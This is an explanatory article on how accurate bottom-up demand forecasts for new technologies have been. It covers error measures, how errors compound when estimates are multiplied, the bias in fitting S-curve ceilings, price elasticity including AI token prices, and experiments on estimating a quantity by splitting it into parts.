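# How accurate bottom-up demand forecasts for new technologies have been

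## What a bottom-up demand forecast is and how to score one

A bottom-up demand forecast estimates how much of something people will use by multiplying the number of users or devices by what each one uses. Suppose a country has 100 million households, and a forecaster expects 30% of them to own a new device in ten years. The forecaster also expects each owner to run it for 2 hours a day and the device to draw 0.1 kilowatts. The 30 million devices would then use 73 kilowatt-hours a year each, or about 2.2 terawatt-hours (2.2 billion kilowatt-hours) in total. Replacing the wattage with a price gives a sales forecast, and replacing it with computing operations gives a forecast of computing power. The earliest case with a detailed record is the set of traffic counts behind British railway schemes of the 1830s and 1840s.

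Each quantity in the multiplication is called a factor, and the sources of these factors vary widely in quality. The number of households comes from a census and changes slowly. The wattage comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which often lists the device's maximum draw, and that may be well above its ordinary draw. The 2 hours a day may come from a survey, an analogy with something people already own, such as a television, or a guess. Wattage multiplied by hours over a year gives the use per unit, here 73 kilowatt-hours a year.

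The 30% is usually the weakest number. Forecasters often get it by asking people whether they would buy. McBurney, Parsons and Green (2000), in *Forecasting Market Demand for New Telecommunications Services*, describe a common way of turning the answers into a forecast, which is to count 80% of those who say "very likely", 65% of those who say "likely" and 50% of those who say "neither likely nor unlikely". If 10%, 20% and 20% of a sample give those answers, the forecast is 8 + 13 + 10 = 31% adoption, and about a third of that comes from people with no view either way. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Demand Forecasting*, are more favourable to surveys, citing a review of 47 comparisons, with over 10,000 subjects, in which intentions and behaviour were strongly related. But they add that surveys work best when respondents have relevant experience, and that errors in the answers are worst when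 the situation is new to them, as it is with a new product.

Analogies can also mislead forecasters. Many people expected CT2, a cordless telephone service, to repeat the success of the early mobile networks because the technologies were so similar. It failed in Western countries. McBurney and his co-authors write that this was arguably because consumers who knew about mobile phones expected it to do more.

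### Trends and adoption curves

A top-down forecast projects the total directly, without forecasting its parts. If national electricity use has grown by 2% a year for two decades, the forecaster assumes it will keep growing at that rate. This requires only past data on the total. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) notes that the past becomes a poor guide if the forces that shaped the trend change substantially.

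The label "top-down" has two meanings. In research on the electricity use of data centres (the buildings that house servers), it usually means adding up consumption figures from companies or governments. Energy economists use it for models that derive consumption from economic growth or employment. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, proposed calling the first approach "aggregated totals" to avoid confusion. A top-down study in the data centre sense may contain no forecast.

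An adoption curve describes how the number of adopters changes over time, and so it can supply one factor of a bottom-up forecast. *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (2025), a study of how communities take up renewable energy, sets out the shape that such models share: growth starts slowly, takes off at a tipping point, begins to slow at an inflection point and levels off at saturation. Marketers borrowed the mathematics from the study of epidemics. A common form is

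N(t) = a / (1 + b·e^(−kt))

where N(t) is the number of adopters by time t, a is the saturation level, k sets the speed, and b sets how far below saturation the curve begins. In the early years the term b·e^(−kt) is much larger than 1, so the curve is close to (a/b)·e^(kt). That is plain exponential growth, and the ceiling a enters it only through the ratio a/b. Early sales therefore reveal the speed of growth and almost nothing about where it will stop. Take two invented products that both start with 100,000 owners and have k = 0.5 a year, one with a ceiling of 10 million owners and the other with a ceiling of 100 million. After four years they have about 690,000 and 730,000 owners, a gap that ordinary noise in sales data would hide. After fifteen years they have 9.5 million and 64 million.

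Before launch, the forecaster lacks even those early sales. McBurney and his co-authors, who had almost thirty years' combined experience working for and advising telephone companies, state that methods which need historical data cannot be used for entirely new services. Forecasters of new technologies therefore tend to multiply together quantities they can find data on, such as the number of households in a census and the hours a day people already spend on something similar. Green and Armstrong use the example of very expensive cars, where nobody has a good feel for the total but the number of households and the share with incomes above $500,000 can both be estimated.

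Planners also use the component forecasts directly. A telephone company has to know how many calls will run between which exchanges and how many customers each shop will serve, and a single growth rate for the whole market doesn't provide either figure. A forecast for a global satellite phone network may need to estimate the calls from each small region of the earth to every other region at each hour of the day. The largest model that McBurney and colleagues had worked with took up 6.6 gigabytes, with a 55-megabyte file of input assumptions.

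### Demand, supply and measured use

People use "demand" to mean what customers would use at a given price, what suppliers can deliver, or the use that meters and sales records show. In the invented example, 30 million households may well want the device at $200. If factories can make only 20 million, the meters will register 1.46 terawatt-hours instead of 2.19. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026), a paper on stock-keeping, states that recorded sales equal the smaller of demand and inventory. Once stock runs out, sales records don't show how much more people would have bought.

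Computing power is in that position now. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said that its cloud business, AWS, has already sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). For as long as that lasts, growth in AWS's measured use will depend mostly on how fast Amazon can build. Some forecasters account for the supply limit. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes projections of data centre electricity "demand", but these are forecasts of use, because their key input, as the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* explains, is industry projections of server shipments, with supply constraints taken into account. Lists of planned projects, by contrast, overstate demand. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects that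 not all of the planned data centres will go ahead, and observes that operators often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

A forecast can be scored only against measured use, because nobody can observe what people would have bought at other prices or with more supply. If supply fell short, a forecast of what people wanted may score badly even if every factor in it was right. A forecaster whose numbers were too high can also always say that the demand existed but went unmet.

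The "measured" demand used to score a forecast is often an estimate, too. Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed over 100 studies and data from 60 large operators, and could only narrow the electricity use of the world's data centres in 2023 to between 300 and 380 terawatt-hours. A forecast of 350 terawatt-hours could therefore have been anywhere from 17% too high to 8% too low. Where meter readings are missing, researchers calculate power use from equipment counts. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses reported or validated power for each AI data centre where it exists. Otherwise, it multiplies the number of server racks by the typical power of a rack or, as a last resort, the number of AI accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) by the power each one draws. A bottom-up forecast can thus be scored against another bottom-up estimate with some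 of the same weaknesses.

### Measures of error

The forecast ratio is the outcome divided by the forecast. If the outcome is 1.46 terawatt-hours, the invented forecast of 2.19 has a ratio of 0.67. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too high, and a ratio above 1 means it was too low. A forecast of double the outcome scores 0.5 and a forecast of half the outcome scores 2, so the ratio treats overestimates and underestimates alike. The usual percentage error, which divides the miss by the outcome, is +100% for the first and −50% for the second, so an average of percentage errors weighs overestimates more heavily.

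The forecast ratio does not reflect the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, but the error in the growth rate does. If use was 0.1 terawatt-hours when the forecast was made, the forecast implied growth of 36% a year for ten years, and actual growth was 31% a year. If actual use is a third below the forecast after ten years, the forecast overstated each year's growth factor by about 4%. The same shortfall after three years would mean overstating it by about 14%, a much worse performance with the same forecast ratio.

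Growth rates also bring out mistakes about the starting point, which matter for new technologies because nobody may know the present level well. O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, separated these for the yearly forecasts of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. They wrote the visible error as

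V = B + T − Var

where B is the error in the starting level, T is the error in the trend, and Var is the distance of actual use from its own trend in the year in question. The minus sign is there because a cold winter that pushes use above its trend makes the forecast look too low. The fluctuations alone came to about 1% on average, which no model of long-run trends could have removed.

The timing error is how many years early or late use reached the forecast level. At 31% a year, 1.46 terawatt-hours becomes 2.19 in a year and a half, so the invented forecast was a year and a half early. In a mature market that grows by 2% a year, the same forecast ratio of 0.67 would mean a delay of about twenty years. The timing error may be more useful than the forecast ratio to someone deciding when to build a power line, but it can't be calculated if use levels off below the forecast.

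When a forecaster states a range, one can also check whether the outcome fell inside it. A single hit proves little, since a wide enough range will contain any outcome, so the check needs many forecasts. Ranges given with 80% confidence should contain the outcome about eight times in ten. Scenarios without probabilities can't be tested this way. Forecasters do badly on this test. Green and Armstrong report that when statistical methods produce 95% intervals from historical data, outcomes often fall outside them more than half the time. They also report that over 11 years of forecasts by 22 economists, outcomes fell outside the economists' own ranges about 43% of the time.

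Some forecasters reject accuracy as the standard. McBurney and his co-authors argue that it is a poor test when the people who produce a forecast can influence the market, and would instead judge a forecast by how convincing its reasons are. The National Research Council's committee preferred to ask whether a forecast led to better decisions. The EIA describes its projections as statements of what may happen under given assumptions, including that current laws generally stay in place. These views have some merit, and an analyst can separate errors in the assumptions from errors in the model. But the best argument for judging accuracy is in McBurney's own paper. Companies asked investors for about $50 billion for global satellite phone services, and most investors paid only after seeing market research that forecast enough customers. The research convinced them, but two of the three operators,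 Iridium and ICO, went bankrupt.

### Right totals, wrong factors

A good forecast ratio can also flatter. Here is the invented forecast again, with a different outcome:

| Factor | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 100 million | 120 million |
| Share that own the device | 30% | 20% |
| Hours of use a day | 2 | 5 |
| Power while running | 0.1 kW | 0.05 kW |
| Electricity a year | 2.19 TWh | 2.19 TWh |

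The forecast ratio is exactly 1 even though every factor is wrong, the hours by a factor of 2.5. The errors cancel here, but they need not. Anyone who relied on the individual factors would have been misled. With every device running at once, the forecast implied a peak load of 3 gigawatts, but the actual peak was 1.2 gigawatts.

The EIA's forecasts of total US energy use from ten to thirteen years ahead were off by about 4% on average, but larger errors in their components had offset each other. Total use is economic output times energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output. O'Neill and Desai scored these two separately and found that, at horizons of ten years or more, output forecasts had been too high and intensity forecasts too low, each by more than 15%. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, which covers forecasts from 1982 to 2003, found that low errors in the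 total also concealed much larger errors in sectors such as housing, industry and transport. The 4% average is therefore weaker grounds for trust than it seems, since the next set of errors may not offset each other.

### Which forecasts to count

Collections of failed forecasts cannot show how accurate forecasts usually are, because people forget the ones that came out about right. Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, catalogued the failures of long-term energy forecasts and concluded that they had missed every important shift in two generations. O'Neill and Desai scored every yearly EIA reference forecast they could and found an average error of about 2% at horizons of up to nine years. The two results are compatible because they cover different horizons and years. Smil looked at long-range forecasts over a period that included the oil crises of the 1970s. The EIA series began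 in 1982 and, as O'Neill and Desai point out, ran through two decades without a major energy crisis. Measured accuracy therefore also depends on which years are included.

Famous successes are not a reliable guide to a forecaster's skill either. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists to show that correctly forecasting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who often makes wild forecasts will correctly predict more rare extremes than a careful forecaster, but will be wrong about nearly everything else. Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly forecast high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd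 and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

Investment decisions also affect which forecasts can be scored, especially for new technologies. If market research had found few customers for satellite phones, investors would not have funded the project, nobody would have launched the satellites, and there would be no outcome to compare with the forecast. The forecasts that can be tested therefore tend to be the more optimistic ones, even if forecasters as a group are unbiased.

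A fair score therefore needs every forecast that a source made and one scenario picked in advance. Choosing the scenario afterwards allows the cherry-picking of extremes that Kamiya and Coroamă warn journalists against. The EIA comes close to this standard by comparing the reference projections in its annual outlooks from 1994 to 2018 with what happened, and it finds an average error of 8.2% for total energy consumption. As the EIA explains, this is a simple average over all editions and years, so it mixes forecasts for next year with forecasts for two decades ahead. O'Neill and Desai objected to this averaging in an earlier edition of the agency's review and sorted the errors by horizon instead. This leaves few cases at the long horizons, which matter most for power stations and railways. The 8 to 10% error they report for 14 and 15 years ahead comes from a single forecast.

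## How errors combine when estimates are multiplied

Multiplying several estimates also multiplies their errors. In the household example, suppose the number of households, which comes from a census, is exactly right and only three factors are in doubt: the 30% of households that own the device, the 2 hours a day and the 0.1 kilowatts. If 45% of households buy the device, run it for 3 hours a day and choose models that draw 0.15 kilowatts, each factor is 1.5 times higher than forecast. Actual use is then about 3.4 times the forecast (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or 7.4 terawatt-hours instead of 2.19. If all three factors were 1.5 times lower, use would be 0.65 terawatt-hours. These worst cases are rare if the three errors are independent.

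### Independent and shared errors

Errors that multiply on an ordinary scale add on a logarithmic one. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the forecast ratios of the three factors and R is the forecast ratio of the total, then

ln R = ln r₁ + ln r₂ + ln r₃

A factor that comes out at 1.5 times its forecast contributes +0.405, and one that comes out at its forecast divided by 1.5 contributes −0.405. Three errors of +0.405 add up to 1.216, and e^1.216 is again 3.4. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015), a paper on safety engineering, also uses logarithms and assumes that each one follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Each factor then has a lognormal distribution, and so does the product. This is a natural choice when each number is affected by many small multiplicative errors, as *Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015) explains. Large forecasting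 errors may well be more common than a bell curve implies, so the figures below probably understate the errors.

Let s be the standard deviation of a factor's logarithmic error. With s = 0.405, about 68% of outcomes fall within 1.5 times of the forecast in either direction, which is a reasonable meaning for "typically off by 1.5 times". When the errors are independent, their squares add:

s(total) = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

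Three independent factors with s = 0.405 have a combined s of 0.405 × √3 = 0.702, and e^0.702 is 2.0. The total is typically off by a factor of 2.0, not the 3.4 that would result if all three errors pointed in the same direction, because independent errors often partly cancel.

Because the squares add, the least accurate estimate contributes most to the total error. Suppose the share of owners is typically off by a factor of 2, the hours by 1.5, the wattage by 1.2 and the number of households by 1.05. The total is then typically off by a factor of 2.28. Perfect data on wattage would reduce that only to 2.24, so refining the engineering numbers barely improves the forecast. Perfect knowledge of the share of owners would reduce it to 1.56.

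All this assumes independence, which is hard to defend when one person with one view of the market chose every factor. Suppose the forecaster expected the device to cost $200 and it costs $100. More households buy it, and some of them choose a bigger model. One mistake has pushed two factors the same way. If n factors have the same typical error s, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

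s(total) = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For three factors that are each typically off by 1.5 times, it gives:

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the total |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.6 times |
| 0 | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 3.4 times |

When the errors have a correlation of 1, the worst case is also the typical case. A forecaster who reports the 2.0 figure is therefore making an assumption about how the errors are related, usually without data to support it.

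### Cancellation

In the earlier example where the forecast ratio was exactly 1, the logarithmic errors were +0.18 for households, −0.41 for the share of owners, +0.92 for the hours and −0.69 for the wattage, which sum to zero. Errors offset each other like this fairly often by luck alone. If three independent factors are each typically off by 1.5 times, about 11% of forecasts will still land within 10% of the outcome, though the people who made them have no more skill than the other forecasters. Large errors also offset each other in the traffic estimates of some early British railways.

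Some cancellation has a cause. A device that draws half the power is cheaper to run, so people may leave it on for longer, in which case a forecaster who overestimated the wattage will also have underestimated the hours of use. Late buyers may also use a product less than enthusiasts do, so underestimating the number of owners goes with overestimating their average use. These mechanisms make the errors negatively correlated and the total more reliable than its parts. But someone has to show that the mechanism exists and will continue. Adoption stops growing when a market is saturated, while use per unit can keep rising for decades, so two errors that balance in year ten may no longer balance in year twenty. An accurate total can result from either a dependable offset or a coincidence, so the factors need to be scored separately to tell which it was.

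### Best guesses, averages and ranges

Forecasters usually multiply their best guess for each factor. If a best guess is a median, meaning that the outcome is as likely to fall above it as below, then under these assumptions the product is the median of the total. The average of the total is higher, because the distribution is lopsided: use can come out 5 terawatt-hours above a forecast of 2.19, but it can't come out 5 below. For a lognormal quantity, as *Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010) sets out for measurements in nuclear physics, two parameters fix both the average and the spread. The relation is

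average = median × e^(s²/2)

With s = 0.702, the average is 28% above the median, at 2.80 terawatt-hours compared with 2.19. If the three errors share a single cause, the average is 2.1 times the median.

The median is a good answer for a single forecast. But if a company adds up median forecasts for fifty markets, the total will tend to be too low even if each forecast is sound, because medians of skewed quantities can't be added the way averages can. Multiplying the average of each factor fixes this when the factors are independent, as *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (2014) explains for calculations in cell biology. It doesn't work when the factors depend on each other. For example, if high adoption tends to go with heavy use, the product of the averages is still too low.

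Forecasters often multiply all the low values to get the bottom of a range and all the high values to get the top, which here gives 0.65 to 7.4 terawatt-hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's range for the electricity use of American data centres combines assumptions this way. *Arithmetical Tugs of War and Benford's Law* (2014) points out that the highest values of two random quantities rarely turn up together in a simulation, and neither do the lowest. Suppose each factor has a one-in-six chance of exceeding its high value and the same chance of falling below its low value. If the three factors are independent, all of them exceed their high values together about once in 250 times, and the combined range contains the outcome about 92% of the time. With six independent factors, that would rise to almost 99%. If the three factors move together, their combined range contains the outcome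 only 68% of the time. The endpoints are the same whether or not the factors are independent, so a range of this kind has no probability attached until the forecaster specifies how the factors are related. Running a simulation that draws all the factors thousands of times requires the forecaster to do this.

### Growth rates and years

A growth forecast is also a multiplication, with one factor for each year. If someone forecasts growth of 40% a year and actual growth is 30%, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.4/1.3, or 1.077, after one year, 1.4 after five years, 2.1 after ten and 3.0 after fifteen. The error grows this fast because it has the same size and direction every year. Independent yearly errors of the same typical size would leave the ten-year forecast off by a factor of only about 1.3. Over a long horizon, the average growth rate therefore matters much more than yearly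 variation around it.

The same logarithms convert an error of level into a timing error:

years early or late = ln(size of the miss) / ln(1 + growth rate)

A forecast that is off by a factor of two is off by 2.6 years if the quantity is actually growing 30% a year around the date in question, and by one year if it is doubling annually. AI companies' spending on computing power has grown faster still. *Our latest work* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If those rates held, a twofold error would equal six months at Anthropic and between seven and eight months at OpenAI.

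A forecaster of a fast-growing quantity can be wrong by a factor of two and still have the date nearly right. This helps a regulator who wants to know when a threshold will be crossed, but is much less help to a company that has ordered twice the chips it needs. The date also stays nearly right only if fast growth continues. If growth slows from 30% to 10% a year, the delay from a twofold overestimate increases from 2.6 years to more than seven.

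### The ceiling of an adoption curve

Growth does slow at some point, and a bottom-up forecast of a new product usually needs the level at which adoption will stop. Early sales say little about it, as the two invented products with ceilings of 10 million and 100 million owners showed. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) gives a formula that shows why. If Y is the present number of owners, q the early growth rate and r the growth rate now, the ceiling m is

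m = q × Y / (q − r)

The estimated ceiling is sensitive to the gap between the early growth rate, q, and the current growth rate, r. The smaller of the two products has a true ceiling of 10 million and an early growth rate of 0.5 a year. When it has 500,000 owners, its growth rate is still 0.475. If noise in the sales data makes that look like 0.465, the formula gives a ceiling of 7.1 million. At 0.485 it gives 16.7 million, and at 0.5 it gives no finite ceiling. Once the product has 5 million owners, an equal error in the growth rate moves the estimate only between 9.6 and 10.4 million. For Canada's solar panels, the 2019 paper obtained a ceiling of about 3 gigawatts, barely more than the country had already installed and half the government's minimum target. The paper dismisses the figure as trivial because the uncertainty was so large.

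Early estimates of a technology's adoption ceiling often don't scatter evenly around the true value. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated adoption curves with a known ceiling and added noise, then fitted curves to the part of the data a forecaster would have had, 10,000 times for each stage of adoption. With the fitting method that matched the noise, the median estimate at 5% adoption was about 0.4 times the true ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times. The bias lasted until adoption reached 30 to 40% of the ceiling. A more common method, which fits the curve directly to the raw numbers, had a better median of about 0.7, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling, so it is close to useless at that stage.

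The growth rate came out about right in both cases, but many pairs of ceiling and turning point fit the early data almost equally well. Fitting programs tend to produce a low ceiling and an early turning point. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. In Wagenvoort's simulations, the typical forecast made at 5% adoption followed the true curve until about 20% and then fell below it.

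Wagenvoort proposes correcting the estimated ceiling by simulating curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, measuring how far their fitted ceilings fall below the true ones, and scaling up the original estimate by the same proportion. In simulations at 5% adoption, this removed the bias from the median, though the middle half of the estimates still ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value. The correction works only if adoption follows the assumed curve and the noise has the assumed form. Wagenvoort also applied it to global solar capacity, where the estimated noise is about five times the level in the main simulations, but warns that the method does worse in such conditions.

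The direction of the bias is less certain than its existence. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) repeatedly refitted curves for household solar panels, removing the latest remaining month of data each time. The estimates became stable only once the data extended past the peak in new installations. Their bias was in the opposite direction to that in an earlier study, possibly because the model or the fitting method differed. Forecasts also depend on the choice of curve. For mobile data, Ihle, Marsden and Frizlen, writing for the consultancy NERA, found that an S-curve gives much lower forecasts than exponential growth.

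A forecaster with only early sales data would therefore do better to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as the number of households or the record of similar products, and to give it a wide range. The forecast will eventually be wrong by the same factor as the ceiling. If the ceiling is set at 0.4 of its true value, actual demand will eventually be 2.5 times the forecast, even if everything else is right.

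### Price, adoption and use per unit

The ceiling itself depends on price, and so does use per unit. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand. Demand is elastic, with an elasticity above 1, if a price cut of some percentage raises the quantity by a larger percentage, as Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, define it. When engineers halve the electricity that a device needs, they also halve its running cost, and people use it more. If the elasticity stays constant, the results are:

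| Price elasticity | Hours of use | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

The economist William Stanley Jevons described the case in the last row in the 1860s, when more efficient steam engines were raising Britain's consumption of coal. A forecaster who lowers the wattage and leaves the hours alone is assuming the first row, perhaps without noticing. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, call this forecaster the "efficiency optimist". Their "lazy economist" leaves energy use unchanged because the price of energy hasn't changed, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of one.

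The price of artificial light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, after inflation, and consumption rose 40,000-fold. Incomes and population also grew, so price explains only part of the rise. The price elasticity of demand climbed to 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s and then fell quickly in the twentieth century, so an estimate from one generation would have misled forecasters in the next.

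Estimates for computing disagree in a similar way. Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, along with more recent studies that find 0.63 to 0.94 for most groups of cloud machines and about 0.5 in another setting. For AI, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. They compared companies that sell the same model at different prices and found an elasticity of 1.11 for tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill use. Much of that response is customers switching sellers, so the elasticity of the whole market must be smaller. They conclude that a price cut is unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, but leave open a larger effect over years, as firms find new uses.

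A natural experiment in the summer of 2026 had the same limitation. OpenAI cut the list price of Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80% (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), and a temporary discount on OpenRouter brought the total reduction to 90%. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold, and use of a mid-range model with a 60% reduction rose 5.6-fold, so spending on both must have increased. But the models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use was probably rising anyway, and about three quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models. The figures are therefore weak evidence about total demand, though they show a lot about competition between models. An earlier study of the same marketplace, *State of AI* (2026), found demand inelastic overall, although people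 used some very cheap models for far more tasks and consumed more tokens in total.

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen 1,000-fold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. A forecast that multiplies more tokens by a steadily falling cost per token would not account for that move.

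Forecasters of AI's electricity use have to assume how much use rises as prices fall. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7, based on studies of internet services. The choice within that range matters much more for large price changes than for small ones. If the price halves, use rises by 15% at an elasticity of 0.2 and by 62% at 0.7. If the price falls 1,000-fold and the elasticity stays constant, use rises 4-fold at 0.2 and 126-fold at 0.7.

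## Experiments on estimating a quantity from its parts

Multiplying estimates can also multiply their errors, so the usual justification for splitting a quantity into factors is that people can guess the parts much better than the whole. If the errors are independent and three factors are estimated equally well, their product is as accurate as a direct guess when each factor's logarithmic error is 1/√3, or 58%, of the direct guess's. People who are typically off by a factor of 10 when they guess a total can be off by a factor of 3.8 on each part and do equally well. If their direct guess is typically off by only a factor of 1.5, they have to estimate each part to within a factor of about 1.26 to match it. Splitting should therefore help most with quantities that people know almost nothing about.

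### Questions with a known answer

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through newspaper advertisements at the University of Oregon and asked them ten questions with answers in almanacs and fact books. Chance decided whether a person guessed an answer directly or guessed a set of parts that led to it by arithmetic. The error was the larger of the estimate and the true answer divided by the smaller, so a guess of half the true value and a guess of double it both score 2. The average errors (geometric means) were:

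| Question | True answer | Error of direct guesses | Error with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
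| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting a question into parts reduced the error on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, and three of those reductions were larger than chance would explain. It raised the error on three of the four questions with small answers, though the increase was clear only for the immigration question.

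MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the gain on the large quantities when they describe it as roughly 20-fold. They subtracted one error from the other (33.9 − 1.7 for the area of the US) and took the median of the differences. The errors are ratios, so it is more natural to divide them, which gives a 50-fold improvement for car accidents, a loss for *TV Guide*, and improvements of 1.7-fold and 6.6-fold for the other two questions. The 50-fold figure is also doubtful. According to the same paper, a quarter of the people who split the accident question arrived at 1.2 million or less, at least 20 times too low. Those answers alone would push the average error above 2, so one of the published numbers must be wrong.

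Estimating from parts improved accuracy most where the direct guesses were wrong in the same direction. At least three quarters of the people who guessed directly put the number of car accidents below about 1.5 million, and at least three quarters put the area of the US below about 2 million square miles. MacGregor and Armstrong had expected this, reasoning that people with no feel for very large numbers fall back on a number that sounds more reasonable. Asking people to estimate the parts can correct a shared bias like this, whereas asking more people the same question doesn't.

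An earlier experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) used 16 similar questions, which MacGregor and Armstrong sorted by the size of the answer and by how much 45 people's estimates varied. Six questions, including ones about gasoline, cigarettes and the mail handled by post offices, had very large answers and widely varying estimates. On these, the typical error was a factor of 99 for direct guesses and 3 with splitting. Five questions, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages, had smaller answers and similar estimates. On these, splitting did slightly worse, with a typical error of a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.8 for direct guesses. The other five questions fitted neither group.

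Forecasters don't know the true answer, so they can't use it to decide whether to split a question into parts. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore suggest putting the question to about 20 people first. They recommend splitting it if the top quarter of the guesses averages seven digits or more and the answers vary less with splitting than without. In their experiment, the top quarter of guesses gave a good indication of how many digits the true answer had.

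Splitting the questions removed many of the wildest errors but did not increase the share of answers close to the truth. People who guessed directly got within 10% of the truth on 11% of their answers, though they had expected to do so on 39%. People who split the questions did so on 9%, and had expected 33%.

### Parts that are no easier than the whole

The immigration question shows how splitting a quantity into parts can fail. One part was the US population, then about 260 million, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of two. The remaining parts have to multiply to roughly one in 90,000 to reduce that population to 2,800, and people probably estimate tiny fractions no better than huge totals. Participants' answers to every part varied as widely as the direct guesses. A sales forecast for a niche product that starts from the national population has the same form.

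*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports an experiment even closer to a demand forecast. Business students estimated how many handwritten postcards arrived after a radio station and a chewing gum company promised a free rock concert to the Philadelphia high school that sent in the most. The split version of the question asked for the population of the area, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those students who took part and the number of cards each participant wrote. The last two are an adoption rate and a use per unit, and the business students had no statistics for either. Splitting the question cut the median error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, but the errors were still too large for the estimates to be useful in planning.

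The answer was 66.5 million. If 300,000 students had taken part, each would have written about 220 cards, a number few people would guess for a chewing gum contest. MacGregor and Armstrong later reported that the 1975 paper had misprinted the figure as 66.5 billion, and that other papers had repeated it without question. Dividing by the number of students would have exposed the mistake, since it implies more than 200,000 cards each. Splitting may be more reliable for checking someone else's total than for producing one.

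The other four questions in that study were more ordinary, from the number of American families to the weight of the tobacco crop. The 151 students worked in three groups, and splitting a question did worse than estimating directly in only one of 13 comparisons. For tobacco, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split ones. But the size of the gain varied between groups. The median direct estimate for tobacco was off by a factor of 103 in one group, 18 in another and 9 in the third, and each figure came from only about 25 people.

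### How far the result holds

MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting a quantity into parts only when it is highly uncertain and people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the total. It warns that estimates made by multiplying parts are especially sensitive to correlated errors, and advises using several estimates and several different splits of the same question. Green and Armstrong report the review's main result as a 42% reduction in error when uncertainty was high, based on 15 tests in three studies. The 1975, 1988 and 1994 experiments had three, six and six large, uncertain questions, which also add up to 15, so these are probably the same tests and not a separate confirmation.

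MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1993 experiment by Hora, Dodd and Hora in which splitting the problem into parts gave better estimates of three quantities of at least eight digits, one of them a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports that graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions more accurately when they judged conditional probabilities that a formula then combined. Their answers also changed less when they retook the questionnaire. Combining the judgments seems to help by averaging out random errors and restraining overly extreme judgments.

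In most of these experiments the researchers chose how to split the quantity into parts, but a working forecaster has to do this alone. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon compared eleven students who made their own splits with eleven who were given one, using two questions. Those who made their own did worse on both, though the groups were too small for the difference to be significant. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people can learn to build complete and useful splits for checking a number, but that a wrong fact in one part can seriously bias the result.

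### Estimates of software projects

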